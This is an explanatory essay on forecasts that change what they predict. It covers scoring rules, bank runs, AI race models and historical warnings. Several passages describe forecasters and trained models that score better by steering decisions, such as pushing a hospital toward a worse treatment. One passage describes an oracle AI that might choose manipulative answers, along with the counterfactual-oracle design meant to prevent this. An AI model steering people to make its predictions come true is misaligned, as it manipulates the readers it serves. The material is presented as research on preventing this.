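In some decisions, choosing any option gives you a reason to prefer another. The standard example is in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

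Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death keeps an appointment book, written in advance from very reliable predictions of where people will be, and that a person dies only if he is in the city listed in the book. Say the predictions are right 90 per cent of the time. If the man decides on Aleppo, there is a 90 per cent chance that Death will be waiting there, so he would do better to stay in Damascus. If he decides to stay, then for the same reason he would do better to go to Aleppo.

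The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called a decision *ratifiable* if it still looks best to someone who supposes that he has finally made it. Neither city passes this test. As the man leans towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Aleppo is in the book, which makes him lean towards the other city. His deliberation can settle only when he thinks the two cities are equally likely to be in the book, and then he has no reason to prefer either. Tossing a coin would help if Death could predict decisions but not coin tosses. The man would then have an even chance of survival and no reason to go against the result. If Death can predict coin tosses as well, his chances go back to 10 per cent.

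Ratifiability is a test for decisions, as self-consistency is for forecasts, and it has the same weaknesses. It rules out both cities in the Damascus case, but it can allow both staying and withdrawing in the bank case. If depositors are so alike that each takes her own decision as a sign of what the rest will do, a depositor who decides to stay will expect the others to stay and will be content with her choice, while one who decides to withdraw will expect a run and be glad she withdrew.

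### Why a conditional forecast can escape the loop

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by giving a conditional forecast. The October 2025 paper *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows this with a simplified version of Covid policy, in which policymakers order social distancing if the published probability of a large outbreak is above one half. Cases are certain to be few if they order it and many if they don't.

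As with the health ministry's vaccine, no single probability is correct, because a low forecast leaves the outbreak certain and a high one prevents it. Suppose the forecaster instead publishes two probabilities of a large outbreak, 100 per cent without distancing and 0 per cent with it. If the policymakers choose the action with the lower probability, they order distancing, cases stay low, and both figures are correct. The forecast affects which action the policymakers take, but not what follows from each action.

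Only one of the two figures can be tested. Once the policymakers order distancing, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and a forecaster who had put that risk at 60 per cent would have looked just as accurate. The paper mentions a 2021 project whose forecasters avoided this problem by limiting their Covid forecasts to periods too short for new health measures to make much difference. That makes the forecasts easier to check, but less useful to anyone deciding on new measures.

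The two-figure method depends on an assumption, which is that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it names. The paper proves that this condition is essential, in the sense that somebody who knows only which things affect which can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only if the condition holds. It can fail in several ways:

- **Readers react in other ways.** Suppose the risk without an official order is 90 per cent if people carry on as usual. A frightening forecast persuades many of them to stay at home anyway, and the risk without an order falls to 60. The figure of 90 is now wrong, and correcting it will change how many people stay at home.
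- **The action is too vague.** Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines a professor who asks how much she would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants but does not say what she would order. A forecast that she will dislike the food may lead her to order something cheap, which she then dislikes.
- **Something else affects both the action and the outcome.** If ministers order distancing mainly when they have seen alarming hospital figures, large outbreaks may be more common after orders than without them, even though every order reduces the number of cases. A forecaster who reports these frequencies will make distancing look harmful.

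Suppose Death's appointment book lists the city where he will meet a man, and an oracle tells the man that he will die in Aleppo and live in Damascus, so he stays in Damascus. If Death foresaw both the message and the man's response, the book lists Damascus, and the oracle was wrong. The reverse message fails in the same way. What awaits the man in each city depends on the forecast, because Death has already taken it into account.

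Past records may not reveal whether the assumption holds. Suppose an engineer always forecasts a 70 per cent chance of flooding when the river reaches five metres. Every town that received this forecast also had a five-metre river, so one cannot use the records to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the water. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* identifies conditions under which one can. The engineer might add a little random variation to the forecasts, so that towns with the same river level receive different figures. Rounding can also help, because two towns whose rivers differ by a centimetre may then get forecasts of 60 and 70 per cent. Separation may also be possible if the forecasting model responds to the data in a more complicated way than the floods do, which leaves differences between forecasts that the river level does not explain. All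 three methods require a record of the forecasts, which many organisations do not keep.

### How accurate scoring can reward steering

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster needs a reason to give it. A *scoring rule* scores forecasters by comparing their forecasts with what happened. It is *proper* if honest probabilities earn the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if all other forecasts earn a worse one. Squared error is strictly proper when forecasts cannot affect events. If the chance of rain is 20 per cent, a forecast of 20 per cent has an expected squared error of 0.16, lower than the 0.1825 for a forecast of 5 per cent.

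The expected squared error has two parts:

expected error = (forecast − true probability)² + true probability × (1 − true probability)

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how hard the event is to predict, and is largest when the event's probability is 50 per cent. A weather forecaster cannot change the second part and so can only try to reduce the first. Steering, described in the previous section, lowers the second part by pushing the event's probability towards 0 or 100 per cent.

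*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses two simple models of how a forecast can change the probability of the outcome. In the *drift* model, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as when a forecast of inflation leads people to buy early, which drives up prices. If p is the probability before publication and α is the forecast's influence, the new probability is α × forecast + (1 − α) × p.

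If a harm has a 20 per cent chance of happening and a forecast has an influence of 0.25, an honest forecast of 20 per cent leaves the risk unchanged and has an expected error of 0.16. By Chan's formula, the best-scoring forecast is 5 per cent. It lowers the risk to 16.25 per cent, so it is wrong by more than 11 percentage points, but its expected error is only about 0.149. If the risk starts at 80 per cent, however, the best-scoring forecast is 95 per cent, and publishing it raises the risk to 83.75 per cent. Under drift, the scoring rule rewards forecasters for understating unlikely harms and exaggerating likely ones, and the exaggeration makes the likely harms more likely.

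In Chan's *reversion* model, extreme forecasts push the probability back towards 50 per cent. For instance, if forecasters call a candidate certain to win, some supporters may stay at home and make the result closer. This reverses the forecaster's temptation. If the harm again starts at 20 per cent, a forecast of 20 per cent raises the risk to about 31 per cent. The best-scoring forecast is about 32 per cent, which raises the risk only to about 24 per cent. So a client who suspects a forecaster of steering cannot correct the figures without knowing how readers react.

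Chan also considers audits, in which the chance of a penalty rises with the forecast's distance from the original probability. A moderate penalty moves the best-scoring forecast in the drift example from 5 to 15 per cent. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, no finite penalty removes the distortion completely unless the original probability is 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Chan proposes paying a flat fee for every forecast and relying on the penalty alone. This works in the model, but it requires an auditor who can tell how far the forecast was from the original probability, and such an auditor would have little need for the forecaster.

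These results extend beyond the two models. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes rewards a forecast that is not self-consistent, even when readers react weakly and only one self-consistent forecast exists. They also show that if reactions vary smoothly and in a sufficiently random way, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 100 per cent. A self-consistent forecast can score best only if changing it slightly would bring no benefit from steering, which happens only by coincidence.

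In one of their examples, a newspaper forecasts the chance of a bank run. The self-consistent forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. If the newspaper's pay depends on squared error, forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent score equally well, as they did at the panicky bank. But announcing that a run is certain raises the true probability of one to 94.6 per cent and lowers the expected error from 0.09 to 0.054, the lowest available. The newspaper therefore scores best by making a run likely, though it could have published an accurate forecast that left the risk at 10 per cent.

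Oesterheld and colleagues also show how large such distortions can be. With two possible outcomes and squared error, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most the slope of the reaction function times the forecast's distance from 50 per cent. In the drift example, this limit is 0.25 × 45 = 11.25 points, which equals the actual error. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the lists of reported and true probabilities averaged 0.10.

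For events with two outcomes, some scoring rules can make the distortion as small as one likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly readers react. But the stakes have to vary enormously. The forecaster might lose millions of dollars for an error near two thirds and a few cents for the same error near one half. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the distortion arbitrarily small.

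The alternatives they recommend remove the forecaster's reward for changing the event. One is the repeated retraining described earlier. Another is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If every trader is small, none can gain much by moving the price to change the event, and the price ends up close to a self-consistent forecast. Which self-consistent forecast it reaches may depend on the starting price, so even a market without manipulation could settle on predicting the bank run.

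### Making forecasters compete

Even when forecasts are conditional on the action taken, a forecaster can gain by steering people's choice of action, as Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010. In a medical version of their example, a hospital will use whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50 per cent for treatment A and 25 per cent for treatment B. If the forecaster reports both correctly, the hospital uses A and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster still reports B correctly but says that A works only 20 per cent of the time, the hospital uses B and the expected error drops to 0.1875. The forecaster scores better by getting patients the worse treatment, and the lie goes undiscovered because no patient receives A.

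*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that this problem is general. No ordinary scoring rule makes honesty the best policy in every case unless it takes account of how people choose between actions. The available fixes all have drawbacks. The hospital could pay according to how well patients do, but then it has to put a value on every outcome. It could choose treatments partly at random and give more weight to the scores of rarely chosen ones, but some patients would then get treatments that the hospital believes are worse. It could also estimate how unpredictable each outcome was and score only the remaining error, but it would have to see every treatment used at least twice.

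Hudson proposes hiring at least two forecasters and paying each one according to how much more accurate they are than the others, so that one can earn more only if another earns less. Steering the hospital towards an easily predicted treatment then earns them nothing extra, because it makes the prediction easier for all of them.

Suppose both forecasters say A works 20 per cent of the time, and the hospital acts on the more favourable forecast for each treatment. It uses B, and the forecasters tie. Either could do better by telling the truth about A. The hospital would then switch to A, and the honest forecaster would have an expected error of 0.25 against the other's 0.34, an advantage of 0.09. Overstating B's benefits would not help, because the hospital would then use B and the results would expose the exaggeration. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no forecaster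 could gain by changing their forecast alone, the hospital chooses the treatment it would prefer if it knew the truth. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition guarantees this result.

Competition also makes it practical to describe actions in detail, which the professor at lunch failed to do. She can find the best of 1,024 meals in ten rounds by asking which half contains it, then repeating the question for that half.

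The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but real forecasters have different information. Hudson has tested the method only in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, models learned to steer the simulated decision-maker, whose results stopped improving earlier and at a lower level than they did with competing models. The competing models became more accurate, even when they disagreed with one another. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The method also gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that the decision-maker is unlikely to take, and warnings are often about such actions.

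### Forecasts scored only when nobody reads them

Another solution is to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed this method in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for a powerful AI system that can only answer questions, because such a system might choose answers that manipulate its readers. Usually, people read the answer and the system receives no reward. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the system for accuracy. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the system then has no incentive to influence the world, because what happens after people read an answer doesn't affect its reward.

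The drawback is that the forecasts people do read may be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed amount. When people saw it, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 with its forecast hidden earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The self-consistent forecast, which would have come true once published, was 10.5. With training, the network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts remained too low.

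The method also requires withholding some forecasts. If one flood forecast in a hundred is withheld, about one flood in a hundred will arrive without that warning. The system learns only from these cases, so withholding more forecasts speeds up its learning but leaves more towns unwarned. People must not get the same answer from a second system in these cases, because the first system would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second's forecast. A town that expects a forecast every Monday may also be alarmed or reassured when none arrives.

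A warning can help readers by reducing the risk it forecasts, even though this makes its figure inaccurate. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. In the river town, the flood risk without a forecast is 28 per cent. Publishing that figure cuts the risk to 16 per cent, so the town is safer and the forecast is 12 points too high.

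On the island, the same method gives a forecast of 12 per cent, and publishing it raises the risk of a petrol shortage to 16 per cent, even though the forecaster has no incentive to cause one.

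## When do readers' reactions feed the danger?

Fear made a petrol shortage more likely on the island and a flood less likely in the river town. Such a reaction grows or fades depending on how each person responds to what everyone else does.

Economists call actions *strategic complements* if each person wants to do more of them when others do more, and *strategic substitutes* if each wants to do less. Filling up early is a complement, because a driver who sees a queue at the pumps has more reason to join it. Taking a short cut is a substitute, because it saves less time when more drivers use it. Suppose a news report sends 100 drivers to the pumps, and every 100 early buyers prompt another 50. Those 50 prompt 25 more, and the total approaches 200. If a report sends 100 drivers down the short cut, and every 100 extra drivers put off 50 others, the total settles at about 67. If each early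 buyer prompted more than one other person, however, the queue at the pumps would grow until no drivers were left to join it, which is how bank runs work.

### How a healthy bank can fail

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) sets out the standard model of a bank run, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains it with a numerical example. A hundred people each deposit $1. The bank invests the money in projects that return $2 per dollar after two years, but only $1 if the bank stops them after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after a year, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year, and those who wait until the second year share what is left.

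If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out $32. The other $68 doubles to $136, and each of the 75 people who waited gets $1.81. If everyone tries to withdraw after a year, the bank can pay the first 78 people in the queue and has almost nothing left for the rest. The table shows what a depositor who can wait will receive.

| | Only those who need money withdraw | Everyone else withdraws |
|---|---|---|
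| **She waits** | $1.81 | nothing |
| **She withdraws** | $1.28 | $1.28 or nothing, depending on her place in the queue (about $1 on average) |

A depositor should wait if the others wait, and withdraw if they withdraw. The model therefore has two equilibria, and the bank's projects are equally good in both.

Mild worries do not start a run. Waiting still pays $1.44 if the depositor expects half of the others to withdraw, but only $1.16 if she expects 60 per cent to. Withdrawing becomes the better choice above about 56 per cent, so Diamond concludes that an unexpected run needs a trigger that nearly all depositors see and believe that others see. A newspaper story about the bank's poor performance could trigger a run even if many readers knew it was wrong, because they could still expect other readers to act on it.

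The bank could prevent runs by paying only $1 to people who withdraw early, but depositors would then do no better than by investing the money themselves. Diamond and Dybvig examine two other remedies. The first is to stop paying after 25 withdrawals, so that everyone else knows their $1.81 is safe and has no reason to hurry. This works well only if the bank knows how many people really need their money. The second, government deposit insurance, works even if the bank doesn't know this. With either remedy, the same newspaper story would do much less harm, because the reaction function would be flatter.

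### Silicon Valley Bank

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served many American technology start-ups, announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for over $100 billion more on Friday. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning. On Sunday the government promised to protect every depositor in full.

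The announcement was accurate, and the bank was less healthy than Diamond's. Rising interest rates had reduced the market value of its remaining bonds by roughly as much as its entire capital. In *Lecture 3*, Narayanan (2026) distinguishes runs that start with bad assets from runs that start with panic, and this one had elements of both. The losses gave depositors a reason to worry, but most of the bonds would have paid in full if the bank could have held them to maturity.

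The depositors also had unusually strong reasons to watch one another. Government insurance covered only $250,000 per customer, so more than 90% of the money was uninsured. Many of the start-ups shared the same investors, some of whom told them to leave. Diamond notes that a bank is safer if its depositors have no common source of news. The announcement very probably made failure that week more likely, though nobody can say how long the bank would have lasted without it.

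### Why public news has more influence

A public report can change behaviour more than an equally accurate private one. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed why in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), using a model in which people want their actions to fit the facts but also to be close to what others do.

Suppose many investors are trying to judge a bank's losses. A newspaper estimates the losses at $10 billion. Each investor also has a private contact who is as reliable as the newspaper, and one investor's contact says $4 billion. If she cared only about the facts, she would take the average and act as if the losses were $7 billion. If she cares equally about the facts and about matching the other investors, she gives the newspaper twice as much weight as her contact, because everyone else has read it too, and acts as if the losses were $8 billion.

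In general, the weight she gives the public report is

public precision ÷ (public precision + (1 − r) × private precision)

where r is the weight she puts on matching others, and precision is one divided by the variance of a source's errors. With equally precise sources, the newspaper gets half the weight if r is zero, two thirds if r is one half, and 91 per cent if r is 0.9. The contacts' errors largely cancel out across investors, but an error in the newspaper pushes everyone the same way.

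Morris and Shin concluded that better public information can sometimes make people worse off. The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that in their model this happens only if the public report is less than one eighth as precise as the private information, which he thought unlikely for official announcements. His objection concerns whether more accurate public reports do good on average, and it does not affect the finding that readers overreact to public reports when they want to act alike.

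Private information can even remove one of the bank's two equilibria. In a 2005 model by Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner, each depositor has a slightly different estimate of the bank's health. Depositors with terrible estimates withdraw whatever the others do. Those with slightly better estimates know that many others probably have terrible ones and will withdraw, so they withdraw too, and the same reasoning spreads to people with better estimates still. Depositors with excellent estimates keep their money in, which reassures those with slightly worse ones, and so on down. The two chains of reasoning meet at one critical level of health, and a run happens only if the bank is below it.

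A precise enough public announcement can bring back both equilibria because it creates something close to *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. When depositors all have the same figure, they can no longer use small differences in their estimates to work out what the others will do.

### Reactions that fade

Traffic shows the opposite pattern. Suppose drivers can take a ring road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a bridge, which takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. On an ordinary morning, 1,400 drivers would choose the bridge and spend 38 minutes on it. If the radio forecasts the jam, some of them switch to the ring road. Each driver who switches makes the bridge faster for the rest, who then have less reason to leave. When 1,000 cars are left, both routes take 30 minutes and there is no reason to switch. The forecast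 reduces the jam, and the reaction fades by itself unless too many drivers switch at once.

People may also take fewer precautions when someone else's can substitute for their own. A farmer whose neighbours have raised the levee has less reason to buy sandbags. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds something similar among companies deciding when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. A company may hold back to learn from a rival's release. If a warning persuades the rival to hold back too, the company learns nothing by waiting and has more reason to go ahead. But the paper also finds that companies may release too early if being first brings a large advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar.

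### A race in which the shared danger cancels out

Several recent models describe a race to build very powerful AI in which the winner gains a great deal but a disaster would hurt everyone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the racers would not slow down even if a warning convinced them that the disaster would be worse than they had thought.

In Tan's model, two countries are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all human intellectual work. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and brings its owner a benefit V. Otherwise both countries suffer a loss D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

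leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which is better. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose that I is 10, π is 80 per cent and D is 50. Each country prefers to lead if V is above 12.5, but the leader expects a profit only if V is above 25. If V is 20, the leader expects to lose 4, yet it deploys because the follower expects to lose 10. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 25 the "suicide region". If D doubles to 100, the lower limit stays at 12.5 but the upper one rises to 37.5. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result with a different model, in which firms race once the market is larger than a critical size, even though success has a negative expected value.

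Tan applies this to a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces everybody that D is larger than they thought. If both countries think their systems are equally safe, the warning shot changes nothing. If each thinks its own system is safer, it speeds up the race. Suppose a country gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 per cent. If D is 50, it will deploy once V exceeds 6.25, and if D is 100, it will deploy once V exceeds zero. The more it fears a disaster, the more it wants to keep the decision out of its rival's hands. By the same formula, a country that thought its rival's system was *safer* would become more cautious as D rose. Tan cites heads of AI companies who justify competing by saying that they are more careful than others.

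The cancellation in Tan's comparison occurs because a country that waits faces the same danger when its rival deploys. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where not striking first preserves the peace and avoids the disaster, so fear of disaster deters a strike. With the same numbers, a first strike is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds 25, or 37.5 if D doubles.

Most races are probably somewhere in between. Let q be the chance that the rival will deploy if this country holds back, and suppose the two are equally safe and waiting costs nothing else. The country then deploys if V exceeds

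(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) ÷ π

Tan's race has a q of 1 and the nuclear standoff a q of 0. If q is 50 per cent and D is 50, the country deploys once V exceeds 18.75. If a public warning then persuades it that D is 100 and that its rival is 90 per cent likely to go ahead regardless, the threshold falls to 15. A country with a V of 17 would hold back before the warning and deploy after it, even though it now thinks a disaster would be twice as bad. A warning about a technology and a warning about a competitor can therefore have opposite effects, even when they appear in the same sentence.

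### When fear supports a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly all economically useful work, could be in each country's own interest. In their model, two countries each decide whether to race or pause. A country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A country that pauses is less likely to win, but if it wins, its system is completely safe. Losing control harms both countries, and the model measures this harm, C, as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

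For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give the following results if a small technical lead matters a great deal:

- If C is below about 1.6, each country races whatever the other does.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each country wants to do what the other does, so both racing and pausing are equilibria.
- If C is above about 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does.

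Pausing can reduce the danger here, so the danger does not cancel out. If both countries pause, the risk disappears. If only one pauses, that country still has an 18 per cent chance of winning with a safe system. A warning that raises both countries' estimates of C from 1 to 2 therefore makes a joint pause possible, but neither country will pause unless it trusts the other to do the same.

The country that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose one country would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader will pause whatever the other country does, but the other country will still race, because that is its best chance of catching up. It would join a pause only if C were at least 3.6.

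Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes as evidence that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of those letters. The trend seems real, but it does not show that any government puts this cost, C, above 1.6. They also assume that a country can remove all danger by pausing, which favours their conclusion. They acknowledge other simplifications, including that each country chooses only once and that the race ends as soon as one country succeeds.

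### Keeping to a safe pace

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model two firms that improve their AI systems while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Each firm can change speed at any time and respond to the other. There is no danger as long as the better system stays within what safety knowledge can handle. If it goes beyond that, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. *Racing* means going at full speed, and *pacing* means staying level with safety knowledge.

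Suppose that a firm racing at full speed adds 20 per cent a year to its own profits and takes 10 per cent a year from its rival's, and that safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing firm. Suppose too that the risk of disaster is constant whenever a system is beyond the safe level. The results then depend on two critical levels of risk:

- **Below 5 per cent a year, only racing is an equilibrium.** If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow 5 percentage points faster, which more than makes up for the danger.
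- **From 5 to 10 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria.** Both firms would prefer to pace together. But a firm whose rival races anyway would give up 10 points of growth by pacing, so it races too.
- **Above 10 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.** Even against a rival that never slows down, a leading firm gains by pacing for a while.

In this model, a credible warning can stop the race if it raises the firms' estimate of the risk from 4 to 12 per cent, but one that raises it only to 7 per cent makes restraint possible without ensuring it. Within this middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as it does at Diamond's bank, so a prediction that the rival will race can cause the race.

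Restraint is also harder to sustain if each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a firm can then race in secret and keep the lead it has built up when the rival finds out. They find that if firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, pacing cannot survive at all when the risk is below 5 per cent. At a risk of 6 per cent, a delay of 11 months is already too long. At 9 per cent, pacing can survive a delay of about six years, and above 10 per cent it can survive any delay.

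An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational and would stop if stopping made sense. In this model, a firm that stops cannot start again. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the main results. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, the firms may stop at once or race to ruin. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to keep racing forever. A warning that portrays a competitor as reckless could therefore do harm even if it describes the danger correctly.

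### What one careful company can achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going through a "takeoff" that begins with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI better than human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use to make its systems more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research but also means more months of running dangerous systems.

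When the companies compete, each spends 50 per cent on capability research. The takeoff then lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent.

Gan explains the gap by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard to be worth accepting. Under the common rule, the reduction must be 0.25 points, enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A competing company requires about 8.3 points. Of the extra 8 points, 0.5 are added because the company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and 7.5 because delay reduces its chance of winning the market.

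The last figure depends on assumptions rather than measurement. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that competing companies would spend 50 per cent on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that level of spending. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent, but competition for the market explains less of the difference. If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed spending.

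If only one of the three companies adopts the slow pace, the others cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves. Whether rivals slow down at all depends on the size of the prize. When one company holds back a little, the others become more likely to win. If the prize is large compared with what a company would have without it, they have more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain from speed, so they slow down. If the prize is small, they speed up, because an extra month's lead improves their chances more than before. The dividing line is a prize worth three times what each company would have without it when there are three companies, and eight times when there are four.

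Gan's calculations also suggest that the content of a warning matters. If safety research turned out to be a quarter less productive, competing companies would have less reason to delay, because delay would add less safety. They would raise their capability research from 50 to 95 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would reach 89 per cent. A warning that the safety problem may be almost impossible to solve could therefore speed up the race. Good news can also speed it up. If safety research were a quarter more productive, the companies would raise their capability research to 61 per cent, which would cancel some of the benefit.

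### Warnings that rivals do not believe

In these models, the racers generally know how large the danger is. In practice, they may learn about it from a competitor who would benefit if they slowed down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses this problem with two companies that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each company decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

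One result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay in its current state. Each company fears losing its place in the race and therefore requires so much evidence before acting that even a compelling warning does not lead them to act together. Such a warning is neither self-fulfilling nor self-defeating, because it changes nobody's behavior.

The other result is that a company that shows only its most alarming evidence may make its rival distrust everything it shares. Suppose a test raises an alarm in 80 per cent of cases where the danger is real and 20 per cent where it is not, and the rival starts out thinking that the danger is 20 per cent likely. If the rival trusts the company to report its results honestly, an alarm raises the rival's estimate to 50 per cent. But if the rival suspects that, when the test raises no alarm, the company finds something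 else alarming to report half the time, the same report raises its estimate only to 27 per cent, even if the company has been honest.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check the evidence itself. This condition is hard for early warnings to meet, because the company furthest ahead may be the only one with systems capable enough to show the problem.

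### Why the models disagree

The models lead to different conclusions mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what a racer gains by holding back and what its rivals can see.

| | If one racer holds back | What rivals can see | Effect of believing the danger is greater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | The other deploys, with the same risk to both | Nothing in the basic model | None, or a faster race if each thinks itself safer |
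| Roussel and colleagues | It may still win, with a safe system | Nothing, because both choose at once | Pausing becomes possible, then certain |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A leader avoids the danger for a time, but its rival catches up | Each other's progress, immediately or after a delay | Pacing becomes possible, then racing stops being an equilibrium |
| Gan | It reduces only its own part of the danger | Nothing, because each sets one pace for the whole takeoff | Depends on how much safety a delay would buy |

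**How much of the harm each racer bears.** Tan's result would change if whoever deployed an unsafe system had to pay a penalty, because the penalty would not cancel. With D at 50, a penalty of 100 would raise the threshold for deployment from 12.5 to 37.5, the best level for the two countries together. Tan accepts that nobody could pay twice the damage from a global catastrophe, but says a smaller penalty would still help. Regulators would have to collect the money in advance, because a catastrophe might leave nobody to collect it.

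A warning is less likely to backfire when coming second is tolerable. Tan finds that the two countries would also wait until V reached 37.5 if the loser received a third of the benefits. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched countries can sustain a joint pause once C reaches 0.8, instead of 1.6, if the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning. In Gan's model, halving the strength of the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. A warning that describes defeat as a disaster in its own right is therefore more likely to backfire.

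Whether readers' reactions feed the danger depends partly on whether rivals can see each other's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh give good reasons to think that openness helps, because a rival responds sooner to a firm that cheats. But *Racing to Ruin* shows that somewhat faster detection can make things worse by encouraging a firm to take advantage of a rival that stops. Detection has to be faster still to prevent this. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while both countries are far from success but to destabilise it near the end, when a country that learns its rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first.

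## What have studies of warnings outside AI found?

People issue warnings where danger is already high, so harm often follows a warning that did nothing to cause it. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 companies and finds that 100 are weak. Thirty of the weak ones will fail this year, and so will nine of the other 900. If the auditor publishes a warning about each weak company and nobody reads it, 30 per cent of the warned companies will still fail, against 1 per cent of the rest.

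People can also mistake a successful warning for a false alarm, because if they heed it and remove the danger, nothing happens. In the Year 2000 problem, many computers stored years as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. Programmers warned that banks, hospitals and power grids might fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. By common estimates, governments and companies spent more than $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. The usual dispute is whether the repairs prevented serious failures or the warnings were a false alarm.

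The Y2K bug was real. In Sheffield, an unrepaired computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. It is much less clear how much of the spending on repairs was necessary. Sceptics point out that Italy, South Korea and Russia spent far less and also had little trouble. But the countries that relied most on old computers had the most reason to spend, and the others could use software already corrected elsewhere. The comparison suggests that some of the money was wasted, though it doesn't show what would have happened without the warning.

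The same confusion surrounds a report on Covid-19 that Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. They estimated that the epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no measures and people did not change their behaviour on their own. They described this situation as unlikely and gave much lower figures for strict measures. But many readers took the 510,000 as an unconditional prediction and later cited the lower death toll as proof that the model had failed.

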